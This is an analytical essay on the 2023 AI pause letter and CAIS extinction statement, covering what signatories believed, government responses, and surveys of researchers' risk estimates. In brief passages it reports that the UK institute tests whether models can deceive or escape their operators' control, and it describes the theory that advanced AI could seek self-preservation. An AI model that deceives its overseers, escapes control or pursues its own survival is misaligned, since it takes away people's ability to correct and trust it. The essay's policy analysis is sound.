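"Mitigating" could mean anything from paying for more safety research to banning large training runs. A week before the statement's release, Altman and two colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading labs, more technical research and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. Both plans could count as mitigation. The signatories also did not say how large the risk was, how far it should be reduced, or who should do the work.

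The statement also leaves the source of the danger unclear. "Extinction from AI" suggests a system acting on its own, but it could also cover a person who uses AI to kill. NonZero Newsletter noted that someone could use AI to help design a virus that causes an extinction-level pandemic, although the statement lists pandemics as a separate risk.

"Global priority" can be read as a strong claim or a weak one. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who had already criticised the pause letter, took the strong reading in a reply published the same day (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They wrote that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems humanity faces, and they did not think extinction from AI qualified. On a weaker reading, governments would only have to add the risk of extinction from AI to the problems they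 work on.

"Alongside" raises the same difficulty, because it can mean that AI risk is as important as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list. CAIS chose the stronger reading for the headline of its press release, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In January 2026, Krueger (2026) went further, arguing that reducing the risk ought to be an "overriding priority" because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. The word "alongside" doesn't express that view, though someone who holds it can still sign the statement.

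Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, signed the statement, but two days after its launch he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison and thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

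This is awkward for CAIS's second aim. Anyone who used the list to find out who feared extinction would have wrongly counted Schneier. Publishing the list made it common knowledge that several hundred people had signed, but not what each of them believed. Schneier may well be unusual, since "extinction" is a hard word to miss and he is not an AI researcher. But the more loosely a statement is worded, the less each signature shows about what the signatory believes.

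### Hinton's departure and Bengio's change of view

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million (Fortune, 2023). He worked there part-time for a decade and was a vice president and engineering fellow when he left, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. His departure became public on 1 May 2023, four weeks before the statement. He told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it. He also thought scientists should make sure they could control AI before expanding it further, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

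He was not protesting against his employer. In a tweet quoted by WHDH, he wrote that he had left so he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". Still, leaving made his signature more credible. He no longer had a product to promote or an employer to protect, and he was criticising a technology that had made him famous. (He was also 75, so he was risking much less than a researcher in mid-career would have been.)

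Bengio stayed in his university post and changed his mind in public. His *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes the change in unusual detail. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and had followed the argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and carried on with his work. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then seemed to him clearly better at deliberate reasoning, although its basic design had probably not changed.

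Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might supply the kind of reasoning language models lacked, so his own research gave him reason to think the gap could close. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also worried that someone could cheaply adapt a harmless model for malicious use, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He signed the pause letter that spring and the CAIS statement two months later.

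The day after the statement, the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying in the interview, "You could say I feel lost", but Bengio says he never said what was in the headline, to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he said the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea of doing good. He does not dispute that he was questioning the direction of his research.

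The two men's signatures made it much harder to dismiss the worry as something only outsiders or salesmen felt, because both had helped to invent the methods behind these systems and had little to gain by calling them dangerous. Their signatures are weaker evidence that the worry is correct. Bengio admits that researchers have no experience of machines more capable than people and no statistics about what is safe, and that they have to reason well beyond their data. LeCun, with much the same expertise, came to the opposite conclusion.

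### Objections to the statement

The charge of "criti-hype" was stronger this time because people selling the technology had signed, and many critics suspected the statement was advertising. The columnist Brian Merchant had made this argument about Altman in March, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated it on the day of the launch. CAIS invited the suspicion by putting the "CEOs of top AI labs" first in its press release. But a advertising motive doesn't explain why Hinton or a hundred professors signed, and if fear sells AI, Meta had the same commercial reason to sign but didn't. Because the executives may have had mixed motives, the signatures of people without a product to sell are better evidence.

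Some critics also suspected that the large companies wanted regulation because it would protect them. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the government should intervene, and he supported licences for the makers of the largest models. A big company can afford to comply with a licensing system, but a small competitor may not be able to. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that CAIS's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to the executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times recalled that Facebook had once asked for regulation and then got to take part when lawmakers wrote it.

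Dustin Moskovitz, whose money was behind CAIS's main early funder, was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This overlap of interests does not show that any investor influenced the statement, and the signatories did not ask for licences or any other rule. But the statement's brevity made the overlap more of a problem. The signatories agreed that something must be done but left others to say what, and the executives were already discussing that with the president.

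Lazar and colleagues made the most careful case that the statement drew attention away from present harms. They argued that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, as most of them probably did, inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies were more urgent. Lazar and colleagues also thought a malicious person using AI would be able to do any given harm long before an AI system could do it alone.

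Hendrycks replied in the press release that governments had to address misinformation and malicious use as well as the risk of extinction. He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to build institutions for AI. This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma, because a danger that is ten years away can still be urgent if the precautions take ten years. Bengio also poses a difficulty for the critics, because he had worked for years on discrimination and AI ethics and told Obsolete that the choice between present and future harms was a false one.

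Lazar and his colleagues wanted institutions that would reduce today's harms and be able to handle new ones. They did not want governments to ignore extreme risks. People still disagree about how much attention each danger should get and whether talking about one crowds out the other, which researchers later tested in experiments. In a US survey, 59% of people agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up, many of those who disagreed said that other threats were more imminent, according to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

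The May statement also set no deadline and named no person or institution that had to act. Goudarzi (2023) called it "yet another warning". FLI's request visibly failed, but nobody could be shown to have broken the May statement because it required nothing specific. It was therefore easy to sign, especially for the executives, and a signature is weak evidence of what the person will do.

CAIS mainly wanted to make extinction easier to talk about, and it has since become much easier. In the spring of 2023, the White House press secretary laughed at a question about it. In September 2026, a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, spread widely online. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. The statement very likely helped, but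 so did three years of rapidly improving models, and their effects are hard to separate.

### The lab chiefs after signing

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all went on to develop far more capable models. They had not promised to slow down, but anyone who took their signatures as a sign that they would was mistaken. Krueger, who had started the statement, told the Canadian committee that AI companies are "explicitly trying to build superintelligent AI systems" and that the world is still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk.

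OpenAI has also become less friendly to people who talk about extinction. In the spring of 2026 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Lehane was condemning violence and the language he thought had encouraged it, not the 2023 statement. But "doomer" commonly describes people who warn of extinction, as the statement did, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed it. Anthropic, by contrast, has said that governing AI effectively will require more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

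## What governments did after the 2023 letters

Seven months after the pause letter, the EU was negotiating rules for the most capable AI models, Britain was about to open an institute to test them, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre welcomed the order, the British summit on AI safety and the EU's AI Act, but he did not claim that the letter had caused them. His caution was sensible, because ChatGPT had already alarmed many of the same officials and some of their plans predated the letter.

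### How to tell whether a letter had an effect

Five questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

- Did officials cite the letter when they announced or explained the decision?
- Do people who took part in the decision credit the letter?
- Does the timing fit?
- Did officials already have a plan that explains the decision?
- Could something else explain it equally well, such as a new product or company lobbying?

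The first question is the easiest to answer, but a citation can mislead, because politicians can quote famous scientists to support something they have already decided. In the table, "cited" means officials referred to a letter when announcing or arguing for the measure. "Plausibly hastened" means the timing fits and officials very probably knew of the letters, but other causes could explain the decision. "Unconnected" means the decision came first. No measure in the table passes all five tests.

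| Measure | Grade | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU lawmakers' call for rules on powerful models and a summit, April 2023 | Cited (pause letter) | The rules became part of the AI Act |
| AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Plausibly hastened | In force |
| Ursula von der Leyen's call for a global expert panel, September 2023 | Cited (CAIS statement) | The UN has a similar panel |
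| UK taskforce on AI models, March 2023 | Unconnected | Became the AI Safety Institute |
| UK summit at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Cited (CAIS statement) | Other countries have hosted successors |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Cited (CAIS statement) | Still testing models, under a new name |
| US Senate hearings, May and July 2023 | Plausibly hastened | No federal law on frontier models followed |
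| US companies' voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Plausibly hastened | Never enforceable |
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Plausibly hastened | Revoked in January 2025 |
| UN Secretary-General's support for a global AI agency, June 2023 | Cited (CAIS statement) | No such agency exists |
| UN Security Council session on AI, July 2023 | Plausibly hastened | Produced no binding decision |

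### European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as biometric identification, but did not address general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. National governments were debating that gap before ChatGPT's release, according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date*. By the end of 2022, they wanted general-purpose systems to face similar rules if someone could use them for high-risk purposes, as Meyer reported in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (2023).

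The European Parliament took longer. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, who led its work on the bill with Brando Benifei, said that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. By 14 March the two had proposed rules that would have made OpenAI submit GPT-4 to external audits of its performance, predictability and safety, and document any risks it could not reduce. The pause letter came out two weeks later, so it cannot have changed their minds. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, and Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* described it that March as sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board".

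On 17 April, twelve members working on the bill, from five political groups, formally answered FLI's letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements" but agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" (another name for general-purpose models). They also asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit, but did not call for a pause.

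Max Tegmark of FLI seemed content with this. China Daily (2023) quoted him the next day as saying that a key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". His similar account in September is more believable because he was already giving it in April.

The lawmakers agreed on their new text within 11 days, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023), which drew on interviews with four of them and two other people close to the talks. On the day the twelve published their reply, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies be required to disclose any copyrighted material used to train generative AI. This became a core part of the draft, although the pause letter had not mentioned copyright. Reuters describes the letter as adding to pressure that ChatGPT's popularity had already created, which seems about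 right. The letter may have helped the lawmakers agree quickly, but they had chosen their direction by mid-March.

Lawmakers also heard from experts who disliked the letter. Timnit Gebru, one of its leading critics, helped lead a group arguing that regulation should cover general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and apply to the companies that first develop it. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* counted 57 further signatories, both people and institutions. A lawmaker could therefore support these rules without believing that AI might end civilisation.

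The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also lobbied directly. In *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), a paper for the final negotiations, it praised the Parliament for placing most responsibility on the companies that build general-purpose systems. If FLI influenced the final wording, it more likely did so through detailed lobbying like this than through a two-page letter.

Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Apple, Google, SAP and others signed a letter supporting the idea, but a member of the European Parliament called it "a declaration of war", according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023). Negotiators then drafted a compromise that the Council of the EU (2023) described as containing "only very limited obligations" for general-purpose models, with an additional category for models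 that pose "systemic risks".

Under the final Act, officials presume that a model belongs in that category if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. FLI had suggested in its FAQ that computation could measure a model's power. The Act uses that approach, but no known document shows that the negotiators got it from FLI.

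The dispute continued over the code of practice, which explains how companies can comply with the Act. In March 2025 Benifei and other members who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission with "grave concern" about a draft they thought favoured large technology companies, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

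The CAIS statement was cited more clearly by the EU. On 13 September 2023, von der Leyen read the whole sentence to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). According to ANSA (2023), she then called for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN body that assesses climate research. She used the signatories' authority to argue for a specific institution, though the EU could not create a global panel alone. The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, after its own long negotiations.

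### United Kingdom

The British government announced its taskforce in a foreign and security policy review in mid-March 2023, before either letter was published. When it added £100 million of funding on 24 April, it said the money would help Britain build its own AI capabilities and encourage businesses and public services to use AI. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* mentions safety, mostly as a condition for public trust and wider use.

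The emphasis shifted towards safety over the following months. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government quoted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak as saying that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI develops safely. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk.

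TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) seems at first to have the best evidence that the CAIS statement was responsible for the shift. Two people who knew about Sunak's meeting with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei told the magazine that he surprised them by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit that autumn and got them to agree to let British officials test their models before release.

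The dates do not fit well, because the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) puts the meeting on 24 May, six days before CAIS published its statement. Sunak could have heard about the statement early, since CAIS was collecting signatures before the launch, or the two people could have confused this conversation with a later one. According to the government, the four men discussed "existential threats" that day, so Sunak was taking extinction seriously before the statement came out. If TIME is right about the invitation, he was also already planning a summit.

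Events after publication are better documented. Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this," according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. On 7 June the UK government announced the summit, noting that "last week dozens of leading experts" had warned that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. On 26 October, Sunak quoted the CAIS sentence in the speech that announced the AI Safety Institute, according to the transcript *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*. He called losing control of AI one of the "most unlikely but extreme" risks, and Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported his view that it was nothing to lose sleep over.

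The British decisions are the strongest evidence that either letter had an effect. The government cited the statement within eight days and again in October, and its priorities moved in the direction the signatories wanted. The statement gave Sunak a way to justify a summit to the public, though it probably did not give him the idea for one.

ITPro Today's *World leaders are gathering* attributed the summit to other motives: Britain's search for influence after Brexit, Sunak's unpopularity before an election and the hope of economic gain. These explain why Sunak wanted to lead on AI, but less well why he focused on extreme risks, since an investment conference could have served the same purposes.

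The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and 28 countries signed a declaration promising to cooperate on AI safety. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill considered it a success for Sunak because the US vice president and the president of the European Commission both came. The countries also agreed to have a report written on the state of AI science, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both letters, to chair it.

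The institute's purpose, in the words of the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Its staff planned to test models for four things:

- whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon
- whether they could harm society, for example through discrimination or manipulation
- how easily users could defeat their safeguards
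- whether they could deceive or escape the control of the people running them

The institute has far less power than the independent auditors that the pause letter's signatories had wanted. It does not certify models as safe or decide whether companies may release them, and it depends on the companies for access to their models. In 2023 officials asked for the models' weights, which are their trained parameters. When the companies refused, officials settled for testing through a chat interface, according to TIME.

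By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three before their public launch, but it often kept the results private. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Next Web's September 2026 article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* describes the institute's tests of a pre-release version of the OpenAI model, so the access that Sunak negotiated in 2023 continued after his government left office.

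### United States

The letters' influence is harder to trace in Washington. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the CAIS statement, senators asked witnesses about FLI's pause letter. Altman said he would prefer safety standards and audits to a pause, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Although this resembled much of what the letter had asked for, Altman was describing OpenAI's existing schedule, so his answer is not evidence that the letter changed anything.

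The same subcommittee heard from Bengio, Stuart Russell and Amodei on 25 July. All three had signed the CAIS statement, and Bengio and Russell had also signed the pause letter. The letters probably made senators more eager to hear from them, but all three were prominent enough to be invited anyway. Congress passed no law on frontier models, and much of the debate over binding rules moved to the states, as with California's SB 1047 in 2024.

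On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House to have inside and outside experts test new models before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The pause letter's signatories had recommended a similar measure, watermarking. But most of the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, and the companies could go on training such models.

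The White House did not credit either letter. It had published a list of principles for AI in October 2022, and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023, before the CAIS statement. The administration was already working on AI policy, although the pause letter had increased the pressure to act by the time of the May meeting.

Biden's executive order of 30 October was a stronger measure. Developers had to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and had to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that threshold, so existing products were exempt. The order also covered discrimination, workers and privacy, and did not mention either letter. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's existing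 worries. No one has produced as specific an account of the letters influencing Biden.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) claims that the statement "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK". Its evidence for the US is a reply by Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, who told a reporter asking about the statement that "we must first mitigate" AI's risks to enjoy its benefits. Two months earlier she had laughed at a similar question, so the topic had become more respectable, but her reply does not show that any decision had changed.

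President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced around the time of the Bletchley summit, survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The companies had said their commitments would last until regulation replaced them, but nobody could enforce those commitments. The US government was still relying on voluntary promises in September 2026, when Trump and six companies signed a new accord, as the Associated Press reported.

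### United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres invoked the CAIS statement less than two weeks after its release. On 12 June 2023 he told reporters that scientists and experts had called AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war, and that the world must take them seriously. He said he was open to an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI's leaders had proposed something similar in May, so the statement was not the source of the idea. Guterres could not create such an agency himself, and governments have not created one.

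The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July. Britain, which held the council's presidency that month and was already preparing its summit, called the meeting. Guterres told the council that AI's own creators were warning of catastrophic and existential risks. The two invited experts were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the CAIS statement. Diplomats now had the letters as a shared reference point, but the council adopted no resolution on AI that day.

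### Other causes, and the charge of distraction

It is hard to credit the letters with changing policy, mainly because ChatGPT prompted both the scientists and the politicians to act. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the institute's founding paper. If ChatGPT alarmed Bengio and Sunak separately, Sunak could have acted after Bengio without being influenced by him. To credit the letters, we would need evidence that governments treated the risk of extinction differently than they would have in response to ChatGPT alone. Britain comes closest to providing that evidence.

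Company influence is easier to see in how weak the measures were. The heads of the leading labs met Sunak and Harris in person, and the British measures and July White House commitments that followed were voluntary. When lawmakers in Brussels sought binding duties, companies fought the proposals and won concessions. Altman and his colleagues could support a statement on extinction risk and still negotiate over what their companies would have to do about it. When the Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, Benifei said that Big Tech was "sounding the alarm over their own creations" while Europe had proposed a concrete response, according to Finyear's *EU lawmakers vote for tougher AI rules*.

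CAIS also had direct access, and says it was one of the main technical advisers to the British taskforce on the summit's scientific programme. This makes the effect of its public statement even harder to isolate, since the same people may have been making the same case in private.

Some critics think the letters had too much influence. Just before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023) noted complaints about the event's narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* argues more fully that groups worried about catastrophe already had plenty of money, connections to technology companies and a subject that journalists like to write about. In its view, Britain's focus on frontier risks helped the side that needed help least and missed a chance to deal with other dangers.

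This is a fair description of the summit. Sunak had limited time and diplomatic influence, and he used much of both on dangers he thought unlikely. It is less clear that people already harmed by AI lost protection as a result. In a white paper of March 2023, two months before the CAIS statement, the British government had already chosen to rely on existing regulators instead of writing a new AI law, so the summit displaced no bill. The institute included discrimination and other social harms in its tests, Biden's order covered civil rights, and the EU kept its rules on biometric surveillance when it added rules for general-purpose models. The emphasis on future dangers was strongest in Britain, but even there the taskforce money that the government spent on testing models had originally been meant mainly for promoting their use.

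## How far scientists' signatures persuade

When Ursula von der Leyen and Rishi Sunak quoted the CAIS statement, they were relying on the people who had signed it. Neither they nor most voters can check a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet, so they have to decide how much weight to give a scientist's signature.

### When a signature is evidence

A signature is evidence for a claim if the scientist would have been less likely to sign had the claim been false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. A researcher picked at random has a 60% chance of signing a warning if the risk is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't. A signature is then three times as likely if the risk is serious, so the reader should triple the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. A second signature, from a researcher who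 had studied the question separately, would raise the probability to 50%, and a third such signature would raise it to 75%.

Real letters rarely meet these conditions, because organisers have good reason to approach sympathetic people first, and everyone who signs later can see the famous names. If the organiser invited only people who had already said they were worried, those people would have signed whether or not the risk was serious, and the reader should stay at 10%. If the second researcher signed because she trusts the first, her signature adds no evidence and the reader should stay at 25%.

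Expertise matters because an expert's decision to sign should depend on the facts. Machine-learning researchers know how the models work and how quickly they have improved, but predicting the models' effects on society is a different skill. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that specialists in other subjects have often forecast badly, and say they know of no unusual forecasting skill among AI researchers. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

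People also tend to believe someone who speaks against their own interest, as Paul Berg and Geoffrey Hinton did. The interests of AI company employees are harder to identify. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Such a warning could hurt his employer, but it could also make the company's products sound powerful and his own safety work sound necessary. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

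Someone who risks a job by signing a letter probably means it, whereas filling in an online form takes a minute and is weaker evidence of conviction. But greater risk also deters people who agree with the letter, so it attracts fewer signatures, even though each one is more convincing.

### What a list of names leaves out

The number of signatures on a letter does not by itself show what share of a field agrees with it. If 500 researchers in a field of 10,000 have signed, perhaps 8,000 (80%) agree and one in sixteen of those signed, or perhaps only 1,000 (10%) agree and half of those signed.

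Even readers who know the size of the field can't tell from the list how many of the 9,500 people who didn't sign disagreed, never saw the letter, were busy or feared for their careers. They can conclude only that at least 5% of the field agrees, and even that assumes that signing means agreeing. Bruce Schneier and several of the early signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed didn't agree with what they signed.

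Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Even if the 350 or so people on CAIS's launch list were all among them, they would make up less than 2% of the total. Inferring from this that hardly anyone in the field fears extinction would be as bad as inferring that everyone does. Organisers could help a little by publishing how many people they invited and how many declined, but the only way to find out what a field thinks is to ask people who haven't chosen to come forward.

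### Surveys of researchers

Grace and colleagues did this in October 2023, five months after the CAIS statement. They emailed everyone whose address they found, described the survey vaguely to avoid attracting only people with strong views, and offered $50 for taking part. In total, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those with working addresses. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third limited the basic question to the next 100 years.

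AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

| What respondents estimated | Survey | Median | Mean |
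| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 2022 | 5% | 15.7% |
| The same | October 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| The same outcome, through inability to control AI | 2022 | 10% | 20.5% |
| The same | October 2023 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | October 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median for the basic question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two points. A small shift in answers can double the median because people usually answer such questions in round numbers like 5% and 10%. When slightly fewer than half of them say 10% or more, the median is likely to be 5%, and when slightly more than half do, it jumps to 10%. In December 2024, 51% of respondents across the three versions gave at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% in 2023, depending on the version.

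The surveys of 2022 and 2023 allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because both letters came out between them. Researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction hardly changed. On a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Their forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. There was no control group, and only 149 people answered the basic extinction question in 2022, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the letters do not seem to have made researchers much more worried, though they may have made worried researchers more willing to say so, as CAIS had wanted.

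The field was divided on the pause. Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% wanted slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Only 4.8% chose "much slower". The assumption should have made a slowdown more attractive, because it removes the common objection that rivals would catch up during a pause. FLI's signatories therefore spoke for a large minority at most. By contrast, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research higher priority than it did. That view is much closer to the CAIS statement, though the survey did not include the statement itself.

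In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and almost 40% said that development of the most advanced systems should slow, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That is similar to the 2023 figure, but the evidence is much weaker, and with so few respondents we can't tell whether opinion has changed since then.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must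 have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that these risks are overstated. People who hold both views can support a short statement of concern without revealing that they think the risks are overstated.

Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents think of AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. He suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek things like survival, because survival helps with almost any goal. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, so it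 is weak evidence that reading more would change sceptics' minds.

Field also tested directly whether a respected signatory's arguments persuade his colleagues, which few researchers have tried to measure. He randomly assigned respondents to read a passage by Russell, one of two other warnings, or a news story that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated Russell's passage the most favourably, but opinions moved only slightly, and Field could not show that any passage had made a difference. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 20 per passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

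### How much weight the surveys can bear

The number of people invited to these surveys is known, but most did not reply. Grace and colleagues checked whether the people who did were unusual and found nothing that would change the results much, but they could not check whether those who never answered held different opinions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Portfolio reports that the newest survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

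Who is missing from a letter's signatories could matter a good deal. In Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 of 25 leading researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics among them were more sceptical about explosive growth than the people at frontier labs. The interviewees were hand-picked, like a letter's first signatories, so the result does not show that 80% of the field agrees.

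The wording matters even more. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But respondents asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than those who got the basic question, perhaps because a specific danger is easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention a much more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave far lower estimates.

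Some critics think surveys create concern about extinction by asking about it. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) argues that people will supply a number when asked for the probability of extinction, but will talk about misinformation, lost jobs and surveillance when asked what worries them. It cites a University College London survey that asked an open question. An anonymous website is a weak source for the 3% figure, but the general point is reasonable. The other 97% may still think extinction is possible. Someone who thinks misinformation is nearly certain and extinction 5% likely will probably mention misinformation first. Grace's respondents would fit this description, since 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

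The estimates also vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents in December 2024 put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He thinks non-experts can usually trust a consensus but that this field "can't agree on anything". A commenter on his article replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, because governments should want to reduce either enormously. This seems right as an argument for doing something, but it is less useful for choosing between a research programme and a worldwide halt, since a halt is easier to justify at 17% than at 2%.

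### Polls of the public

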